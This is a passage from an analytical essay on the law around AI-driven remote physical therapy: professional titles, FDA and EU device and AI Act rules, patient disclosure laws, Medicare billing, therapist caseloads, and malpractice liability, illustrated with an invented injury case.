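The federation's position is easiest to apply when a physical therapist is involved. FSBPT's *Navigating the AI Frontier* summarises a 2024 talk by Frank Meyers, a lawyer at the Federation of State Medical Boards, who asked who is practising physical therapy when a nurse oversees an AI therapy app. Neither the nurse nor the app has a physical therapy licence. Meyers was giving his own views and posed this as a question for regulators to reconsider. For treatment by human staff, the Texas Board of Physical Therapy Examiners allows only licensed physical therapy personnel to supervise, which excludes even physicians.

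The American Physical Therapy Association (APTA) has focused on what companies may call physical therapy. By June 2024, it had persuaded 46 digital health companies to pledge that only licensed therapists would perform or direct services called physical therapy. APTA's *Digital Health Transparency Campaign* now lists 61 companies, including Sword, Hinge Health and Omada. They also agree that evaluation, diagnosis and planning count as physical therapy only when a physical therapist does them.

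The pledge has two weaknesses. APTA states that listing a company does not mean the association has validated that company's practices. The commitment also does not specify how much a therapist must do to "direct" a programme, so a company could claim to honour it with 57 patients per therapist or with 700.

### Protected titles and Sword's own wording

Many states reserve the terms "physical therapist" and "physical therapy" for licensees, so that patients know who is treating them. In North Carolina, APTA's state branch complained to the licensing board about an app that UnitedHealthcare offered its members. According to the National Law Review, the insurer acknowledged that Kaia and Optum, its benefits manager, had used "physical therapy" in marketing materials, and said the phrase would be removed. APTA (2022) reported the outcome as a success for the profession. The change would give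 patients a more accurate description of the app but no additional therapist.

The newsletter article *When Your "Physical Therapist" Is Literally a Stick Figure*, by benzoperator, accuses Sword of avoiding the protected title "physical therapist". It describes marketing to members of the insurer CareFirst that offered sessions of Thrive, Sword's pain programme, with a "licensed Physical Health Specialist". Sword's own web pages avoid the title less consistently than the article suggests.

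| Sword web page | Name for the service | Name for the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Move, for minor aches and prevention | Movement plans | Physical Health Specialist |
| Overview of Sword's programmes | Digital physical therapy (for Thrive) | Clinical Specialist, "your PT", Doctor of Physical Therapy |
| Thrive, for CareFirst members | Virtual joint and muscle health solution | Team of experts, "your physical therapist" |
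| Thrive, another version | AI physical therapy solution | Care team |

Sword Health's *Your whole-body solution for a pain-free tomorrow* says the specialist in Move holds a Doctor of Physical Therapy degree. Sword Health's *A better way to feel better personalized for you* uses several titles for the clinicians in its programmes. The CareFirst version of Sword Health's *Relieve pain from the comfort of home* does not call the service physical therapy, but it invites patients to meet their physical therapist. Another page with the same title calls the service AI physical therapy.

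Sword therefore still uses the protected title, although the emails in the newsletter may have been worded differently from the web pages. The newsletter also speculates, without offering evidence, that the specialists are AI characters. A doctorate is not a licence, but Sword's American terms state that all its professionals hold the licences or credentials their work requires.

Someone who evaluates a painful shoulder and prescribes treatment for it may be practising physical therapy under a practice act, even if the company gives them a different job title. Move is harder to classify, because a fitness trainer might also offer plans for building strength and avoiding injury.

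Since January 2026, California's AB 489 has prohibited AI products from using terms that falsely imply that a licensed professional is providing the care. The term "AI physical therapy" is easier to defend when a licensed therapist evaluates and follows the patient than when she is involved only if something goes wrong.

UK law protects the titles "physiotherapist" and "physical therapist", as Sword Health's *Terms and Conditions* for Europe explains, and only people registered with the Health and Care Professions Council may use them. It is less certain how a law about people's titles applies when others call software an "AI physiotherapist", as a headline about Flok Health did.

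### When exercise software is a medical device in the US

In the US, whether exercise software counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do, and the FDA can use advertising as evidence of that intent. Software that helps healthy people stretch is usually a wellness product, but it probably becomes a device if it is sold as a treatment for chronic back pain.

The FDA's general wellness guidance, revised in January 2026, still leaves low-risk products largely alone if they promote a healthy lifestyle and make no claim to diagnose or treat disease. Move's goals of better flexibility and healthy habits fit this description more easily than Thrive's promise to relieve chronic pain. A footnote on Sword's pages attributes Sword's claims and clinical results to its services, "not to the medical devices that may support such services". It is uncertain how much weight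 the FDA would give that distinction if patients experience the device and the service as one treatment.

Separate guidance, revised the same month, covers software that helps clinicians make decisions. Under a 2016 federal law, such software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a measuring system.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient.
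- It gives its recommendations to a health professional.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The table shows how these conditions apply to the kinds of software used in these programmes. The answers are inferences, and a product's details could change them.

| What the software does | Is it probably a device function? | Main reason |
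|---|---|---|
| Recommends a treatment change to a therapist from motion data | Yes | It analyses a pattern from sensors or a camera |
| Recommends a treatment change directly to a patient | Yes | No health professional receives the recommendation |
| Recommends exercises to a therapist from her written notes | Perhaps not | It may meet all four conditions |
| Reminds a patient to do today's session | No | The task is administrative |

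Showing reasons for a recommendation, as Sword's tool does, helps software meet the fourth condition but cannot make up for failing the first. The revised guidance is more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. This leniency may seldom apply to exercise, because a therapist can often reasonably make a session harder, make it easier or leave it unchanged.

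The fourth condition concerns what the software lets a professional review, not the therapist's caseload. In the 2022 version of its guidance, the FDA did consider time pressure, because people who must decide urgently are more prone to automation bias, but it was addressing urgent medical decisions, such as those in an emergency. A therapist with 90 seconds per session is also short of time, even though none of her patients' exercise changes is urgent.

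Even if the software is a medical device, the FDA may not have tested its advice, such as when to add a third set. Sword advertises "FDA-listed medical devices", but a listing is a manufacturer's notice to the agency that it sells a product, so a therapist should not take it as evidence that the FDA has checked the software's advice. The Digital Therapist's FDA code covers exercise equipment that takes measurements. Products under this code are normally exempt from premarket review, though one that works in a fundamentally different way can lose the exemption.

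### Europe and the UK

Sword's European terms describe its Digital Therapist as a medical device under UK and EU law. EU rules usually place software in class IIa or higher if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, and an outside body must then assess it before sale. Britain's rules derive from an older EU directive that leaves more software in class I, where makers can certify many products themselves. Britain also accepts EU certification, so Flok Health could use its class IIa certificate to offer automated treatment to NHS patients.

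The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside assessment. People must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use, which means understanding its limits, staying aware of automation bias, and being able to disregard or override its output. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

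This comes closer to addressing high caseloads than any of the American rules, because a clinic could hardly claim to support a therapist's oversight if it left her no time to review the data. But the Act sets no maximum caseload, and the oversight it requires varies with the system's risk, autonomy and setting. It does not require a therapist to approve every exercise in advance, so a service like Flok's could comply by using other safeguards if it operated in the EU.

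*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed these duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A separate duty to tell people when they are interacting with AI, unless it is obvious, has applied since August 2026.

Companies can find their own products hard to classify. Sword's European terms also cover an AI assistant for parents, which gathers information and passes clinical questions to a paediatrician. Sword concedes in the terms that there are still "open questions" about the assistant's status under device law and the AI Act. This assistant does not prescribe exercise, but a physical therapy assistant that asks about new numbness and decides whom to alert would raise similar questions.

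### When must patients know that AI wrote a message?

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a covered provider uses generative AI to write to patients about their health. The message must say that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. In a live chat, the AI notice must stay visible throughout. Messages about appointments or bills do not need the notice.

The law exempts any message that a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed. This is sensible when a therapist reads a draft, compares it with the patient's record and corrects it. But AB 3030 sets no minimum time for the review, and a hurried one can leave a patient with less reason to question the advice than no review. Suppose the clerk asks whether to push through her pain, and AI drafts a reply telling her to continue. If nobody reviews the draft, she gets a notice and instructions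 for reaching a person. If her therapist spends ten seconds reading the draft and sends it, she gets no notice and will probably assume that her therapist wrote it.

At high caseloads, the difference in staff time is large. Patients in Sword's high-caseload group received an average of 25.1 therapist contacts. At that rate, a therapist with 700 active patients on 12-week programmes would have about 1,460 drafts to review each week if every contact were an AI draft. Reviewing them would take about four hours at ten seconds each, or more than 24 hours at a minute each. The exemption could cover either review speed, although approving a draft without reading it should not qualify.

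AB 3030 may not apply to every remote therapy company. It covers health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices, and its definition of a group practice refers to physicians. A professional corporation of physical therapists provides Sword's care in California, and it is less clear whether the law covers it. Sword's American terms state that AI may generate some or all of a message, but AB 3030 requires a notice with each message, which a general warning at registration does not provide.

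By contrast, Texas law SB 1188, in force since September 2025, lets health practitioners use AI for diagnosis and treatment recommendations if they both review the records it creates and tell patients they are using it.

### Medicare pays for minutes

Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays therapists for remote therapeutic monitoring, which means tracking a patient's exercise or response to treatment through a device that meets the FDA's definition. It pays separately for setting up the device, supplying it, and managing the patient's treatment.

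Before 2026, the supply payment for musculoskeletal monitoring required data from at least 16 days in a 30-day period. A patient who kept to Sword's default of three sessions a week would have produced data on about 13 days. Since January 2026, a new code has covered 2 to 15 days of data, so Medicare can now pay for monitoring patients on that schedule.

The management payment used to require at least 20 minutes of professional time in a calendar month. A second new code now pays for 10 to 19 minutes. Both codes require at least one live conversation with the patient or caregiver during the month. A supervised assistant can provide some of the time, but the time software takes to analyse sessions does not count.

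The next table compares these minimums with the time a therapist has. It assumes that she works 40 hours a week, or about 173 hours a month, spends all of that time on active patients, and has no help from assistants.

| Patients per therapist | Minutes available per patient per month | Hours needed for 10 minutes each | Hours needed for 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 182 | 9.5 | 19 |
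| 129 | 81 | 21.5 | 43 |
| 300 | 35 | 50 | 100 |
| 700 | 15 | 117 | 233 |

A therapist with 700 active patients could not work enough hours to qualify for the 20-minute payment for all of them. She could reach the 10-minute minimum for each patient, but this would take two-thirds of her working hours each month, not counting first consultations or administration. Therapists can therefore bill for much larger caseloads under the new 10-minute code than under the old 20-minute one.

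The rule makes ten minutes of the therapist's time a condition of payment, so a company cannot replace all of her time with software and still collect the management fee. This does not guarantee careful review, because she could spend most of the ten minutes on a phone call and never open the session data.

A self-insured employer can agree its own price with the company and does not have to use Medicare's codes or time thresholds. It can therefore pay for recovery rather than minutes, but if it wants every active patient to talk with a therapist monthly, it has to negotiate that into the contract.

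## Who is responsible when an approved programme harms a patient?

American licensing rules make the therapist responsible for a patient's care, but an injured patient can also seek compensation from the therapist's practice, the software company or, with less chance of success, the employer that bought the service.

Court rulings offer little guidance so far. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that most malpractice claims settle out of court and off the public record. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, note a shortage of real negligence cases involving medical AI. The case below is therefore invented.

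### A heavier load, approved in four seconds

A 45-year-old warehouse supervisor is in the sixth week of a programme for back pain. On Monday he writes in the app that his left leg has started to give way on the stairs. The software uses his movement data and pain scores but not his messages, and on Wednesday it proposes that he hold a 10-kilogram weight while bending forward from the hips. The portal shows two reasons: he completed every repetition, and his pain score fell from 4 to 3. His therapist, who has 700 active patients, approves the change after four seconds.

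On Friday he lifts the weight, feels a sharp pain and can no longer raise his left foot. A surgeon removes the piece of disc pressing on a nerve, but the foot stays weak.

The supervisor reported his symptom, unlike the clerk, who told nobody about her foot. The therapist may have been wrong to approve the weight, and the four-day delay in acting on the supervisor's message may also have been a mistake.

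### What he would have to prove

Tacconelli and colleagues explain that in both the United States and Germany, a malpractice claimant generally has to prove that the clinician owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their injury. The duty is easy to prove if the therapist had taken the claimant on as a patient.

The therapist breached her duty of care if she fell short of what a competent therapist would have done in the same circumstances, with the knowledge and resources available. In an American trial, each side hires experts to testify about this, and a jury usually decides. German judges rely mainly on an expert whom the court appoints. Experts in either country would probably say that new leg weakness calls for an examination before any heavier load.

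The therapist could argue that nobody with 700 patients can read everything. The supervisor's lawyer would reply that a competent therapist, whatever her caseload, does not approve a heavier load for a patient whose messages she has not read. The lawyer's argument seems stronger, because otherwise a company could lower the standard of care just by raising caseloads.

Causation may be harder to prove. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), American jurors consider whether the harm would have happened without the careless act and whether it was foreseeable. The supervisor already had a nerve problem on Monday, and he lifts boxes at work. To blame the approval, he has to show that the disc would probably not have given way without the extra weight, and to blame the unanswered message, that a referral on Monday or Tuesday would probably have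 saved his foot.

These are the records his lawyer would want:

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| The message, with the time and name of anyone who opened it | Whether a person saw the warning before Friday |
| The approval log | How long she took, and whether she opened his record |
| A copy of the approval screen | Which reasons she saw, and whether the message appeared beside them |
| Her caseload and that day's approvals | How much time she had for each patient |
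| Staffing plans and any complaints from therapists | Who chose the caseload, and whether they knew of problems |
| The software version and its flagging rules | Why the message did not stop the proposal |
| Scans and examination notes | When the nerve damage happened |

The therapist's four-second review is hard to judge without considering her caseload. First calls with new patients would take her about 29 hours a week. If her patients write as often as those in Sword's high-caseload group, she also receives about 850 messages a week, and spending 30 seconds on each takes another seven hours. In a 40-hour week, that leaves about nine seconds for each of her 1,460 sessions. She spent less than half that time, but even nine seconds would hardly have been enough for a careful review.

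*Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) reports interviews with ten physicians about AI that explains its advice. One was concerned about how a log of accepting or rejecting that advice could affect their liability. Physicians in *It's still 100% on me* (2026) wanted to discuss the AI's output with a colleague and document what they agreed. That would protect both patient and clinician, but a therapist with nine seconds per session doesn't have time to do it.

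### How jurors judge clinicians who use AI

With few real verdicts to study, researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors in invented malpractice cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality such as bleeding in the brain. The later study that Penn State describes gave 282 people the same kind of case. The AI always found the bleed, and the radiologist read the scan either once or twice.

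| What the jurors read about the missed brain bleed | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its "all clear" results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found it, but the radiologist did not | Nearly 75% |
| The AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result | 75% |
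| The AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan before and after seeing the AI's result | 53% |

The second study's preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, gives the counts behind the last two rows as 106 of 142 and 74 of 140. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 11 to 33 percentage points, so the benefit of a second reading is probably real but could be modest. Jurors were 41% more likely to side with the patient after a single reading than after two, which Penn State rounds up to "almost 50%".

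Tacconelli and colleagues tested treatment advice, which is closer to an exercise plan. They repeated an experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which had surveyed 2,000 American adults. In each version of the scenario, a hospital's AI recommends either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy, the physician accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient is harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

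| Physician's decision | American adults (1,202) | German adults (1,358) | German physicians (248) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected standard advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted non-standard advice | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected non-standard advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The article prints 60.07 for one of the German physicians' ratings, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

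Rejecting standard advice lowered the rating by half to three-quarters of a point in each group. Accepting rather than rejecting non-standard advice made no significant difference. Even the lowest average was above 4, the middle of the scale, so participants leaned towards finding every decision reasonable. The researchers excluded nearly half of the American participants for not finishing or for failing attention checks, and tested only one story about one cancer patient.

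Having followed the AI's advice may help the supervisor's therapist a little. But the physicians in these stories apparently considered the advice, whereas she approved the programme in four seconds with an unread warning in her inbox. The finding about second readings may be more relevant, because it suggests that jurors care whether the clinician looked at the case herself. A log showing that she never opened his record would probably hurt her defence more than agreeing with the software would help it.

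In the experiments, a clinician who wrongly overruled the AI also looked worse than one who made the same mistake without it. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the radiology studies, warns that this discourages radiologists from disagreeing with the AI, and that patients then undergo unnecessary tests. A physical therapist who defers to the AI to protect herself may expose the patient to more risk, because deferring can mean adding weight to an exercise, whereas in radiology it often means ordering another scan.

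### The practice that employs her

Under vicarious liability, an employer normally has to pay for harm its employees negligently cause at work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. If the therapist is an employee and a jury finds her negligent, the practice can be required to pay her share of the damages. The claim against the practice would usually be weaker if she were an independent contractor, which matters because Hinge Health's affiliated practice uses both arrangements.

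The practice can also be negligent in its own right. The patient could argue that it gave the therapist more patients than anyone could supervise safely, or that it had no system for getting urgent messages to a clinician. Her caseload would then be evidence against the practice instead of an excuse for her. If the technology company set the caseload through its contract to manage the practice, the patient could make the same argument against that company.

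American states differ in how they turn shares of fault into payments. Suppose the patient's losses come to $400,000, and the jury assigns 30% of the fault to the therapist, 25% to the practice, 35% to the technology company, and 10% to the patient for continuing to exercise on a weak leg. The practice is also liable for its therapist's share, which brings its total to 55%.

| State's rule | Most he can recover | Most from the practice | Most from the technology company |
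|---|---|---|---|
| Each defendant pays only its own share | $360,000 | $220,000 | $140,000 |
| Any defendant can have to pay everything (joint and several liability) | $360,000 | $360,000 | $360,000 |
| Only a defendant with at least 51% of the fault can have to pay everything | $360,000 | $360,000 | $140,000 |
| A patient with any fault gets nothing (contributory negligence) | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The third row depends on the court adding the therapist's share to the practice's. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case in which a court did this. The jury had assigned 19% to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the combined 64% put the employer over the state's 60% threshold. States combine these rules in different ways and add exceptions, but the examples show why where the patient lives may matter as much to his lawyer as who made the mistake.

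### The technology company in the United States

An AI system is not a legal person, so the patient cannot sue it. He can sue the company that made it, but Nguyen and colleagues report that no US jurisdiction has enacted a strict liability rule for AI products. Such a rule would make a company pay for a defect without proof that it was careless. The patient would therefore probably have to argue that the company designed the software carelessly, for example because it could propose a heavier load two days after he had reported a failing leg. The company would reply that the therapist was supposed to catch such a proposal.

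One argument for making the company pay anyway is that it should answer for its software's mistakes as it would for an employee's. Another comes from a 1944 opinion by Roger Traynor, a California judge, who reasoned that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost over all its customers. A company with hundreds of thousands of patients could do this much more easily than one therapist or one patient.

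Jurors may not follow either argument. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 people to divide fault in invented accidents involving generative AI, such as a harmful weight-loss plan or deleted business files. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks in both their cases, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

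In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI (73%), some of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or the person using the AI instead of the company running it. Part of this is rescaling, because when one party drops out, everyone else's percentage has to rise. If only larger shifts count, the figure is 26 of 95 (27%).

The higher figure suits anyone who thinks a company should be fully responsible for its software. The lower one is better evidence that jurors look for someone else to blame. None of the stories involved a clinician supervising an AI system, but the supervising therapist most resembles the user in them, so she could be assigned some of the software's share of the blame. The patient could be too, and in a state with contributory negligence, even 1% of the blame would bar him from recovering damages.

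Hinge Health discloses some of these risks in its annual report for 2025. It warns that AI can produce false output, and that it could face civil claims if it uses its models "without sufficient oversight and governance" or if they rely on poor data, problems that may be hard to detect. If a third party's AI service fails, Hinge Health may face legal claims and be unable to recover its losses from the supplier. It also warns that authorities could interpret the laws on who may practise a profession in ways that limit its use of AI, and that limits on AI support for its care team would raise its costs. That would be a serious problem because the company's membership is growing much faster than its care team.

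Public companies list many risks that never occur, so these warnings are not evidence that anyone has been hurt. The discussion of AI risks also omits therapists' caseloads, which investors would need to judge whether oversight is sufficient.

Hinge Health called its care "largely automated" in its May 2025 prospectus and dropped the word "largely" in its annual report. Both documents also state that clinicians and coaches design and monitor the care. In a lawsuit, an injured patient's lawyer could quote the automation claim to argue that software made the decision, while the company could quote the statement about clinicians and coaches to argue that people did.

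### The technology company in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes injury claims against software manufacturers easier. It counts software as a product and makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable for injuries without proof of carelessness. Member states must put it into national law.

The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", but the old rules apply only to products from before 9 December, so neither set of rules would have covered a product launched on that day. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrects the date.

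Many exercise apps are older than that. According to the law blog Product Law Perspective (2026), they stay under the old rules unless a substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones. An update that let an older app raise loads without a therapist's approval might be enough, because it would change how the product works and add a risk. Adding new exercise videos probably would not be enough.

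If the supervisor lived in Germany and used a newly launched programme, he would still have to prove that the software was defective, that he suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. The company could argue that its software was safe when a therapist read the messages, as its instructions required. But courts must also consider reasonably foreseeable use. A company that advertises a 14-fold increase in therapist capacity, as Sword does, might struggle to argue that it could not foresee hurried approvals.

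The directive also helps with evidence. Once the supervisor shows that his claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant records, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the supervisor shows that it is likely. The company may try to rebut either presumption.

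For an approved programme, the most important difference from American law may be that, under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the patient does not shrink because a third party contributed to the harm. In the example above, a company in a US state where each defendant pays only its own share would owe $140,000. Under the EU rule, if the software was defective, the therapist's approval would not reduce what the company owes the patient, though the patient's own fault might. The company also could not use its terms and conditions to escape this liability, but national law may still let it recover some of the money from the therapist or her practice.

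The directive does not cover the therapist's own negligence, which national law still governs. If the software worked as people were entitled to expect and she ignored a clear warning, the supervisor's claim would be against her and her employer.

### The employer or insurer that bought the service

The injured supervisor's employer is the least likely to pay, because it neither treated him nor made the software. His claim against it would be more plausible if it had known about dangerously high caseloads or earlier injuries and kept steering workers into the programme. An employer that never asked about caseloads would be harder to hold liable, so employers that buy these programmes have little legal reason to ask.

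Under the EU directive, a business that merely distributes a defective product is liable only if the injured person cannot identify a responsible company in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month. It is uncertain whether an employer that offers an app as a benefit would count as a distributor.

### Should the person who approved it answer for it?

Many clinicians think the responsibility is theirs. One physician in the interview studies said, "I'm the prescribing physician, it's still 100% on me." *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* reports interviews with British clinicians, administrators and AI developers. Most agreed that clinicians should bear ultimate responsibility, though many debated how much of it developers and health organisations should share. *From Assistance to Autonomy* cites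 surveys in which the public mostly holds physicians responsible, while physicians more often name developers and institutions.

The best argument for this view is that a patient needs someone with the knowledge and authority to say no. If therapists weren't responsible for what they approved, they would have less reason to read it first, and the company could still advertise that a licensed professional approves every change.

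Madeleine Clare Elish, then a researcher at the Data & Society Research Institute, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, blame often falls on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over the system. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but here the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the people behind it.

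One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early news reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators relied on a misleading reading. Managers had also put up with a recurring fault and told workers to cut corners on valve tests. Elish argues that blaming the operators alone hides the role of the people who designed the control room and ran the plant, though she does not claim that the operators did nothing wrong.

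The supervising therapist did not set her caseload, design the portal or choose what appeared beside each proposal. She could have objected to having 700 patients, but someone in her position might hesitate, given that Sword dismissed about a sixth of its therapists in October 2024.

However, she did control the approval. If she had left the proposal alone, the supervisor would have carried on without the weight. Her caseload explains why she did not read his record, but she could still have let the proposal wait. It is fair to hold her responsible for that decision, but if her employer penalised therapists for leaving proposals in the queue, the employer should share the blame.

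She had much less control over the unanswered message. It was one of about 850 that week, and the company had evidently built nothing to flag a patient whose leg was giving way. Even if she had refused every heavier load that day, his message would still have been waiting and his nerve might have got worse. Holding her solely responsible for the delay would make her a moral crumple zone.

Slightly different facts would change this judgement. If the message had appeared beside the proposal, she would have had no good excuse, even with 700 patients. With 57 patients, she would have received fewer than 70 messages a week and had time to read them all, so the delay would have been largely her fault too.

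If the therapist becomes a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures she had little control over, vicarious liability limits her financial loss because the practice would normally pay for her negligence. But it does not protect her licence, and a state board could discipline her even if a court put most of the fault on the companies.
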